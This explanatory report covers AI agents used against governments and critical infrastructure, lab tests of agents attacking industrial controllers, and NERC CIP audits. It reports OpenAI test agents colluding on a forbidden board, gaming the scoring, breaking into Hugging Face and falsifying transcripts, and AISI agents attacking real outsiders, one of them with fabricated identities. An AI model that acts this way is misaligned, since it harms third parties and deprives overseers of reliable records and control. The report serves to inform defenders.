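In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had recovered 1,395 files that the attackers' AI system had generated. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Dream's findings that, over about four days, up to eight agents worked in parallel through 12 waves of attacks, breached 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Some agents rechecked what others had found before the system treated it as confirmed. The espionage group of 2025 had needed people to catch Claude's false claims, so this rechecking is a step towards doing without human checkers.

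The published evidence shows that the agents went on to scan energy companies for weaknesses, but not that they entered any of them. Dream's own post, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes the agents "scanning them all in parallel". A scan checks for a way in, and organisations connected to the internet are scanned constantly. Several accounts nonetheless say that the agents compromised the companies. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy-sector companies. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the attackers expanded their operations to them, and CBINEWS lists them among the organisations that the attackers penetrated.

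TechRadar points out that Dream's report does not identify the AI model, includes no confirmation from a victim and gives none of the technical traces that would let other researchers check its claims. The report's summary also mentions installed backdoors, but according to its detailed account, a login requirement blocked one of them.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed part of the story the next day. Blanchard and Satter (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the ministry had found hackers combined manual work with AI agents in July attacks on government agencies. This "hybrid" approach is less autonomous than the attack Dream described. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective.

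People also had to build the system. A Dream executive told Lagonsin that such operations used to need a sophisticated team and months of work, and that every component of this one was publicly available. But according to CyberScoop, Dream also wrote that making the components work together at this level took careful adjustment. Publicly available parts reduce the work needed for a second attack far more than for the first, particularly if someone shares the finished system.

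### Breaches in the autumn of 2026

That sharing seems to have happened by the autumn. By November, free software that directs groups of AI agents through an intrusion was used widely enough that several governments issued warnings within days of each other. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA declined to tell The Record how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

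In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) reports warnings from other countries. Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions involving an AI agent. The victims included critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. Italy's cybersecurity agency described a system of six agents that compromised large numbers of computers within hours without human help, and warned that such systems give inexperienced attackers a reach they rarely had before.

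Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained high-level access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland typically spent months inside their victims' networks. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's speed advantage, because those attackers were preparing to disrupt equipment, which takes longer than reaching an administrator's account. Still, a defender who used to have weeks to notice an intruder in the office network may now have only a few hours.

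CISA found that the agents use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers, but faster and against more organisations. Existing defences therefore remain useful, but a utility that was too obscure to attract a skilled human team can no longer rely on being ignored. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were struggling to run the software and were asking for tutors on Russian-language forums. Gray expects others to start renting it out as a ready-to-use service, as happened with ransomware.

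These warnings show that AI agents can get into organisations that run essential services, but they do not report that an agent reached a control system or interrupted a service. The official category of "critical infrastructure" includes banks, hospitals and telephone companies as well as power grids, and even at a power company an intruder may have reached only email.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

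A person chose the targets in Monterrey and Taiwan. In July 2026, however, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had only asked them to take a test of hacking ability. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, and five days later the two companies jointly attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

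OpenAI then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent the following days working together to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

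The agents attacked Hugging Face because they had worked out that it might hold information about how the test was scored, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber response team, says they aimed to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators examined the agents' reasoning directly and are the better source. Neither aim required harming Hugging Face, and breaking into a utility would not have helped with either. An agent with a different task might have a reason to enter a utility's network, though, and its supervisors might not foresee that reason.

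Hugging Face's own defences, which relied heavily on AI, detected the intrusion. That is encouraging for organisations with similar defences, but a small water utility would not have them. The investigators examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified about 7% of them, so the records of what happened were partly unreliable. Investigators of a power failure would have the same difficulty if agents had tampered with the logs. The inquiry was short, and the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises.

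Two weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, found something similar in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

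The behaviour was heavily concentrated in one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but that rate cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish whether or when the agents had recognised that their targets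 were real.

AISI's agents took their first unauthorised actions on 25 July. The specialist government institute did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July, then stopped all the runs within about an hour. It concluded that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow and had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

CERT-EU notes that Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to organisations' working systems, and Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* reports a similar admission from Meta. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases and warned against treating them as one problem, because different controls had failed in each. It also observed that all three cases arose in evaluations with reduced safeguards, not in ordinary commercial use. They are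 therefore good evidence that agents can attack a third party without being instructed to, but they don't reliably indicate how often a customer's agent would do so.

### Mistakes by an operator's own agents

An infrastructure operator's own agent could also cause an accident. Unlike an attacker's agent, it has a legitimate account and doesn't need to break in. If staff let it adjust equipment, it could make a harmful change to a pump or breaker without any failure in the network's security.

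In May 2026, CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and other agencies published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Paone, 2026, *U.S., Australian cybersecurity agencies release guidance on ‘careful’ adoption of agentic AI*). According to CISA's notice, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to monitor them continuously. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* adds that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks. This sensible advice would have helped in the AISI case, where agents had open internet access but needed only part of it. But it is not binding, and operators gain most from agents that can act on important systems without waiting for approval.

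In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner forecast that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. As CybersecAsia points out, Gartner published the forecast in a press release without a full method, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at the date or how likely it considers the event. It is also unclear what would count as a shutdown, though a nationwide halt to flights, like the one in the United States in November 2026, presumably would count if AI had caused it.

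The mechanism is plausible even if the date is a guess. Gartner suggested that a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point might be the cause. Ordinary software has already contributed to failures of this kind, as when FirstEnergy's alarms froze in 2003. Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, told CybersecAsia that AI recommendations could lead to unsafe decisions if they override established manual checks. The safety systems and relays that work independently of the control room would then matter most.

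There seems to be no public case of an operator's own agent interrupting an essential service. The nearest everyday example is a trivial one from August 2026, when, according to PBS, a person asked an AI assistant to book a gym class and it booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. A utility whose agent made a comparable mistake might never identify the agent as the cause, since the smaller Polish heat plant mistook a deliberate attack for a contractor's error.

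## How AI agents perform in tests on industrial equipment

AI agents have disturbed physical processes in laboratories, but nobody has publicly shown one doing so in a working plant. Unlike reports of real intrusions, laboratory tests let researchers record every step, repeat the attempt and count the failures. However, most researchers have made the task easier than a real attack by leaving out anyone who might notice the intruder.

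### From the office network to the plant

AISI, the British institute whose own test agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, runs Cooling Tower, an industrial cyber range (a simulated network for testing attack or defence). The attack takes seven steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. The model could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that this does not necessarily show weakness with operational technology, because the model got stuck on the office part of the network.

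AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its reliability, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even one complete run shows that the model can carry out the whole sequence when nobody opposes it.

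AISI's other range, The Last Ones, simulates only a corporate network, through which intruders often reach control equipment. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The April version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The rise from three to six could be luck, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is more capable. In later AISI results, covered in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly completed the simulation.

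Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the strongest closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls and cyber security, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. It reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had got in April. The Decoder puts the gap on this range at about seven months, though AISI considers that figure weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it rests on few scenarios. Developers can close attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025, but this keeps a given capability from attackers only until open-weight models match it.

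### Longer tasks and larger budgets

AISI also estimates how fast these skills are improving. It gives models a large set of separate hacking tasks, notes how long a human expert would need for each, and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/T)

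L₀ is the task length at the start, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated T at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, the length of feasible tasks grows by a factor of 2.8 if T is 8 months and 5.9 if T is 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering, which is a broader skill.

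Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend, and the test no longer fully measured their abilities. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell at what task length it would begin to fail. AISI had also timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

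The larger problem for infrastructure is that these tasks test skills such as analysing software and breaking into websites, each in a self-contained setting. A model that can handle hacking tasks six times as long may still be poor at predicting how a particular turbine behaves. The doubling time therefore gives some indication of how quickly agents are getting better at breaking into networks, but it is a poor guide to their progress in disrupting the equipment those networks control.

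Results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each short task, partly because without a cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A failed run therefore shows only that the model could not complete the task within the limit. An attacker with more money, or one paying lower prices a year later, might get further with the same model.

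### From a controller to a physical process

The best public evidence on physical effects comes from universities in China and Britain. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to computer simulations of four processes, which involved heating or keeping liquid in tanks at the right level. The controllers were real, but the equipment they controlled was simulated, so the tests could not produce actual spills or breakages.

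Each agent could already reach a controller over the network, so it did not have to get past a login like the one that had stopped Claude in Monterrey. It received a description of the process, live readings and a harmful state to bring about, but was not told how the controller was programmed or how to communicate with it. It had to work without help, within 100 actions and one hour. A run counted as a success only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds, according to a record that the agent could not access.

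Before testing any agent, the researchers let each process run undisturbed for an hour to check that it stayed stable, and used their own script to confirm that the harmful state could be reached. They also restored the controller and the process between runs.

Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, and succeeded in 75 of the 240 runs (31%).

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes, out of 16 |
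|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts, compared with an average of 31% across all models, and accounts for half of the successes. Its rate is probably more useful for judging the risk, since an attacker would choose the best model available and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. But even GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts in only nine of the 16 combinations. That might be reliable enough for a criminal who wants to cause damage somewhere, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who needs several plants to fail at the same moment.

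The agent failed in 165 runs. In 98 of them, it never read valid data from the controller. In another five, it read valid data but never changed a value that affected the process. In the remaining 62, it changed such a value but could not produce the harmful state for long enough, because the controller kept correcting the process or the agent had misjudged how the process would respond. In 40 of those 62 runs, the agent still pushed the process into an abnormal state for at least five seconds.

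Brian Proctor thinks the second half of a disruptive operation takes little effort once an attacker has done the first. In the laboratory, that depended on the model. GPT-5.5 went on to succeed in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models together.

More detailed readings from the process also helped agents. When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on two of the controllers with these readings, agents were no better at reaching the controller, but the share of runs that succeeded after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. Access to a plant's monitoring data may therefore be more useful to an agent than it seems, even if the data come from a system that cannot control anything.

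Differences between controllers gave some protection. Agents obtained valid data from two of the four controllers in nearly every run, but from each of the other two in only 12 of 60 runs. When the researchers replaced all four with a software controller that used a single common interface, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. This fits the argument for making backups different from one another. But the protection was weakest against the strongest model, GPT-5.5, which succeeded in at least half of its runs on every controller. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard unfamiliar equipment as a source of delay, and they expect that delay to shrink.

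The controllers' own programs included some automatic protection, but it did not rule out every harmful state. This protection ran on the same device the agent was altering. Many real plants also have a separate safety instrumented system, which makes the result less alarming. Zhou and colleagues recommend a separate system where the consequences of a failure justify it, but they did not test whether one would have stopped the agents.

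### Tests by security and AI companies

Other results come from companies that stand to profit if readers take the threat seriously. Those results may still be right, but the test setups deserve closer scrutiny.

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen published results from one such test. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes and found ways around obstacles. *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026) describes the laboratory as a model of a factory and says the agents moved a robot arm. It also mentions human approval, so the models may not have worked entirely on their own.

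A model meets an objective whether it succeeds once in twenty tries or every time, so meeting all eight does not show how often it succeeds. The study is good evidence that current models can get from an outer network to moving machinery, which agrees with the results from Cooling Tower and the university tests. It is weaker evidence that they could do so reliably or in a plant that Booz Allen did not build.

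Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments and over 200 qualified specialists. Its separate ranking of models, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), says that a leading model can carry out a complete intrusion against a real network by itself, and argues in its subtitle for faster work on AI for both attack and defence.

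The security company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan an attack on industrial systems, without carrying one out. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which called for a complete plan.

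| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models averaged 252 attempts each, so luck cannot explain differences this large. Some models may have refused to help, which would lower their scores even if they had the knowledge. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check that explanation or see whether the best three were the newest. Harry Thomas, a founder of the company, told Sabin that the researchers had used fairly simple software to guide the models and that better software could have raised the scores.

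Testing a written plan also doesn't show whether a controller would reject a command or the process would drift back to normal. In the university tests, these difficulties caused most of the models to fail most of the time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on paper could therefore succeed much less often on equipment.

In other tests, people stayed in charge and used AI for help. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. This result is mainly about how much expertise a human attacker still needs, so it is only indirect evidence about an agent working alone.

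In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, had Claude Sonnet 4 reconstruct attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant, so that the plant's defenders could find weaknesses, fix them and run the same attack again. PNNL estimated that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The attack had more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026).

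People did much of the preparatory work, building the tools Claude used and choosing the attacks it was to imitate. When one tool failed, though, Claude found another way to achieve the same result. Claude saved a lot of time, but the three hours cover only the reconstruction of an attack that people had already specified, not the months that attackers in Ukraine and Poland spent getting in and learning how their targets worked. Sonnet 4 is well behind today's models, so the test probably understates what a current model could do with the same tools.

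### When somebody is watching

AISI's test ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI plans new ranges with monitoring and staff who respond during the attack.

Some evidence suggests that defenders would make a large difference. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated company networks with some defences in place. The agents got past some of the protection, but they left warning signs, struggled with long sequences of steps and did much better in some runs than in others. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the effect of defenders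 more directly. It places AI defenders in the network, lets them change it during the attack, and compares the attacker's results with those from the same network undefended.

Agents' tendency to trigger alarms may be temporary, though. An agent that has never been penalised for triggering alarms has no reason to avoid them, so the undefended tests cannot show how quiet a model could be if told to be careful. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin in October that agents could already survey networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Those tasks are the quieter part of an intrusion, and Shaver's company sells security, but his account is seven months more recent than the British assessment.

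Staff at both AISI and the large Polish heat and power plant missed early warning signs, which only help if somebody acts on them. A test range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a small water utility with no security staff, but it is much less realistic for a company that runs a high-voltage grid.

Besides setting off alarms, a clumsy attack could disrupt industrial equipment, which can react badly to unexpected traffic. Sabin notes that even a failed attempt could interrupt a service. The tests would record such an attempt as a failure for the agent, even if a plant's customers lost service.

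### From one plant to a grid

The tests begin and end at different points, and none covers a whole attack on a real service.

| Test | Where the agent starts | Attempts | Result | Human help | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Inside the network | 10 | 3 completed | None during the run | None |
| Four real controllers | Able to reach one controller | 240 | 75 succeeded | None | Protection in the controller's program |
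| Factory laboratory | Compromised device at the network's edge | Eight scenarios | All objectives met | Possibly some approval | Some obstacles |
| Attack planning | Information about a target | 2,520 | 5% to about 90%, by model | Software guided the models | None, as nothing was attacked |
| Simulated water plant | Attack chosen in advance | Several runs | Reconstruction in three hours | Researchers built the tools | At least one standard security feature |

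The success rates from these tests can't be multiplied together to estimate the chance of a complete attack, because the tests used different models and equipment, and some of them overlap. Attempts in the tests are also more independent of one another than real ones. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But researchers restore the equipment after each attempt, whereas in a real plant a failed attempt may alert the staff, change the equipment or lead someone to block the agent's access.

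Real plants also vary far more than laboratories do. Four controllers and four simple processes are a good start for a university study, but a power station has hundreds of devices from different decades, with undocumented changes. This variety would slow an agent that knew how a product generally behaves but had to work out one particular installation. It would also slow the defenders, who would have to understand the same installation to repair it.

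None of the physical processes in these tests was a grid. When an agent overfills a simulated tank, no neighbouring tank has to take the extra load. To start a cascade on a grid, an agent would have to cause a disturbance large enough to overcome the grid's automatic responses and its N-1 margin. Testing whether failures spread would therefore need agents at several sites at once, with their actions feeding into a model of the grid that included its relays and operators. Nobody has yet combined the laboratory tests, which stop when one process leaves its normal state, with the cascade simulations, which assume that the first components have already failed.

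The tests are even less informative about how long a disruption would last. In the university study, 30 seconds in the harmful state counted as a success, even if the process then recovered immediately. Zhou and colleagues did not measure damage to equipment or let operators respond. If an operator had switched to manual control in the second minute, the score would have been the same, but customers might not have noticed any interruption.

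## What audits under the NERC CIP security standards show

Most of the laboratory tests began with an agent already inside a network or able to reach a controller. Electricity companies try to stop intruders well before that point, and in North America the NERC CIP standards require much of this work. Regulators audit the companies, fine some that break the rules and publish some of their findings. The findings are good evidence of how consistently companies maintain their defences, but weaker evidence of whether those defences would stop a capable attacker.

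### Who writes and enforces the standards

NERC drafts the standards with the industry, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them or orders changes. Companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid must follow approved standards. NERC leaves most of the auditing and enforcement to six regional organisations, though FERC can also enforce the standards. FERC approved the first eight security standards in January 2008, and there are now 12, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal notices. NERC's register listed 1,492 US organisations in June 2025.

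The standards specify the results companies must achieve and let each company choose its technology (FERC, 2026). An old substation and a new control room can meet the same rule in different ways. This is practical and avoids pushing every company towards the same product, but auditors must then judge whether each company's method works, and they rely heavily on the company's own documents.

Companies begin by listing the computer systems that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or were misused. They must ignore redundancy when judging that harm, according to the definition quoted in FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). A company can't leave a control system off the list just because it has a backup, so the standards don't assume that redundancy would confine the harm from a cyberattack. But the 15-minute limit leaves out systems whose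 loss would matter only later. These may include software for sending out repair crews, which can affect how long an outage lasts.

Companies then rate each system by the harm it could do, and the rating determines which rules apply.

| Rating | Typical systems | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The largest control centres | Apply the full set of controls, including background checks, restricted network access, security updates, vulnerability assessments and recovery plans |
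| Medium | Other important control centres, the largest power stations and major substations | Apply most of the same controls, some of them only where the system has outside connections |
| Low | Everything else on the list | Follow a security plan that covers basics such as staff awareness, physical and network access, and response to incidents |

A control centre that runs power stations, for example, gets at least a medium impact rating if those stations can together produce 1,500 megawatts or more within one interconnection. Below that, it usually gets a low rating. This is a reasonable way to focus effort on the most important systems, as long as systems fail one at a time. A low rating reflects the harm a system could cause alone, and many low-impact systems failing together could cause far more.

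### What the standards leave out

The bulk electric system generally starts at 100 kilovolts, so most local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses fall outside the standards. The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit networks of this kind.

Many small generators also fall outside the standards. Most wind, solar and battery plants are covered only if they exceed 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts) and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) set out plans to register smaller plants from May 2026 if they have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. Registration brings these plants under some reliability standards but does not determine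 what cyber security they need. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a progress report by a NERC manager, scheduled a study of that question for the third quarter of the year.

The stricter rules therefore cover a shrinking part of the grid. In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, published in January 2026, NERC (2026) reviewed whether the standards still provide enough basic protection. It found that most operational technology on the high-voltage grid now either has a low rating or falls outside the bulk electric system. NERC warned that an attacker could combine small intrusions at such sites to produce a large effect. Poland's wind and solar farms were such sites, although losing them would not have destabilised the grid that day.

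Other essential services have their own cyber security rules, and some have very few. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates cyber security at nuclear plants, and the Transportation Security Administration has issued security directives for major pipelines since the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. A 2018 law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states check water systems' cyber security during routine inspections, but it withdrew the plan after several states and industry groups challenged it in court.

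Small utilities have also lost some voluntary help. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, that the US cyber security agency had stopped offering six kinds of free assessment. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry group for operational technology security, blamed severe budget cuts. The change came within weeks of the attacks on dozens of American water utilities, many of which could hardly afford to buy the same help.

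### What FERC's auditors found

FERC's staff have audited a few companies each year since fiscal year 2016. They read documents, interview employees, inspect equipment and check samples of records. In 2025, they found that most of the companies' security practices met the mandatory requirements, but possible violations and security risks remained. FERC announced almost the same findings in 2023 and 2024.

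The 2025 auditors found three kinds of problem. The first was in how companies rated their control centres. Some left small generators out when they added up the capacity that a centre ran. One small generator has little effect on the grid, but one company operated more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes in one interconnection. Some companies also ran small generators and large power stations from the same control centre with the same staff. A company that rates such a centre too low may leave out protections that the standards require.

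Outside suppliers caused the second kind of problem. Companies may hire suppliers to do security work, but they remain responsible for it. FERC found that companies generally supervised their suppliers properly, but there were exceptions. One company handed over most of its compliance programme without checking that the supplier carried it out. Another hired a supplier to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the supplier didn't do the work and unnecessary connections stayed open. In a third case, a supplier missed a test, required every two years, of equipment that controls entry to buildings.

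The third problem concerned cloud services, which run on another company's computers. Two companies used them to control access to buildings or networks and could not show that they complied with the standards. Neither had a written agreement with the provider about who was responsible for what. This was partly a problem with the standards, which were written without cloud services in mind and didn't mention them at the time. The findings don't show that the services were insecure. A well-run cloud service may be safer than a server a small company maintains itself, but its customers can't easily inspect it, and a failure at one provider could affect many of them.

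FERC published the next audit report on 13 October 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's account of it, several new solar, wind or battery plants began commercial operation before their owners rated their computer systems. The owners either misunderstood when NERC considers a plant to be in operation or did not know the rule. Some planned to wait until every phase of a project was complete. One company ran above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered.

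The 2026 auditors also found outside firms or affiliates controlling generators for several companies from one place. Each company had rated itself low impact, but together the generators were large enough to make the shared control point medium impact. This is probably the audit finding most relevant to cascading failures, because an intruder at the shared control point might be able to affect all the generators at once, even though the companies are separate on paper. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's 2027 compliance plan lists this aggregation of control among its security risks, so NERC seems to take the problem seriously.

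In the audits, FERC's staff also found that AI tools were increasingly built into networks that the standards protect. Companies generally controlled the tools' access, though in different ways. The relevant standard, CIP-004, mainly governs people, including their training, background checks and permissions. A company can withdraw an AI tool's permissions much as it would an employee's, but it can't run a background check on one. A tool that searches technical documents would count towards the finding, so the finding doesn't mean that AI agents are operating breakers.

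### The same lessons year after year

FERC's 2025 report also lists the lessons from its audits since 2017, and some controls appear repeatedly. This table combines that list with the findings from 2025 and 2026.

| Type of control | Years in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Identifying and rating systems | 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Supervising contractors and suppliers | 2017, 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2025 |
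| Assessing vulnerabilities | 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2025 |
| Limiting network connections | 2017, 2019, 2023, 2025 |
| Replacing or protecting equipment that its maker no longer supports | 2018, 2022 |
| Keeping and testing backups | 2020, 2021 |

The advice to count every generator, including small ones, dates from 2017, and auditors were still finding that mistake eight years later. But the auditors visit different companies, so the table doesn't show that any one company ignored earlier advice. It also doesn't show how common each lapse is, because FERC's staff don't name the companies they audited or say how many there were. Some of the lessons are voluntary suggestions that go beyond the rules, and a topic may appear often partly because auditors choose to look for it.

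The anonymity makes sense because a public list of weak points at named utilities would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company fixed its problems, how large it was, or whether two findings concern neighbouring utilities on the same part of the grid.

### Violations and their seriousness

Enforcement figures cover far more companies than the audits. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 noncompliances in 2025. PRC-005, which covers the maintenance of relays and other protection equipment, accounted for 89, the most of any non-CIP standard.

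The contrast is smaller than it looks because it is between five standards and one. The five average more than 160 noncompliances each, not quite twice as many as PRC-005. Companies also have more chances to violate the security rules, because they have to keep track of every password, update and employee's permissions, whereas they may test a relay only once in several years.

A raw count also gives a late training record the same weight as an unprotected control system. NERC and its regional organisations therefore rate each violation as a minimal, moderate or serious risk to the grid. In past years, most were rated minimal. The 2025 total combines all three levels, so it doesn't show how many of the 800 could have helped an attacker.

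The number of reported violations can rise without security getting worse. Companies report many of their own violations, and a company that never checks for them may report none. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) found that self-reports under the security standards had risen by 50% in four years in the western region, with notable increases in reported lapses in installing security updates and in physical security. In an earlier edition, WECC explained that self-reports depend partly on how good companies are at finding their own mistakes, and also rise when new versions of a standard take effect.

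Paperwork accounts for part of the total. According to PolicyRisk, FERC estimates that the standards require 833,369 hours of record-keeping and reporting a year, an average of about 560 hours for each registered organisation. With that much to document, some companies will do the security work and fail to record it. But records also matter in an emergency, because staff can't tell what an intruder has changed without a reliable record of how the system looked before. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered quickly because it had saved copies of its control programs.

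### The $10 million penalty of 2019

NERC's best-known security penalty shows how small lapses can add up. In January 2019, NERC announced that an unnamed electricity company and its affiliates had agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards, by far the largest penalty under those standards at the time.

| Risk level | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 13 | 10% |
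| Moderate | 62 | 49% |
| Minimal | 52 | 41% |

Nine out of ten violations were below the serious level, but NERC judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. Many were long-lasting or repeated. They involved both physical and electronic security. In its notice, NERC attributed them largely to inattentive managers and poor coordination between departments.

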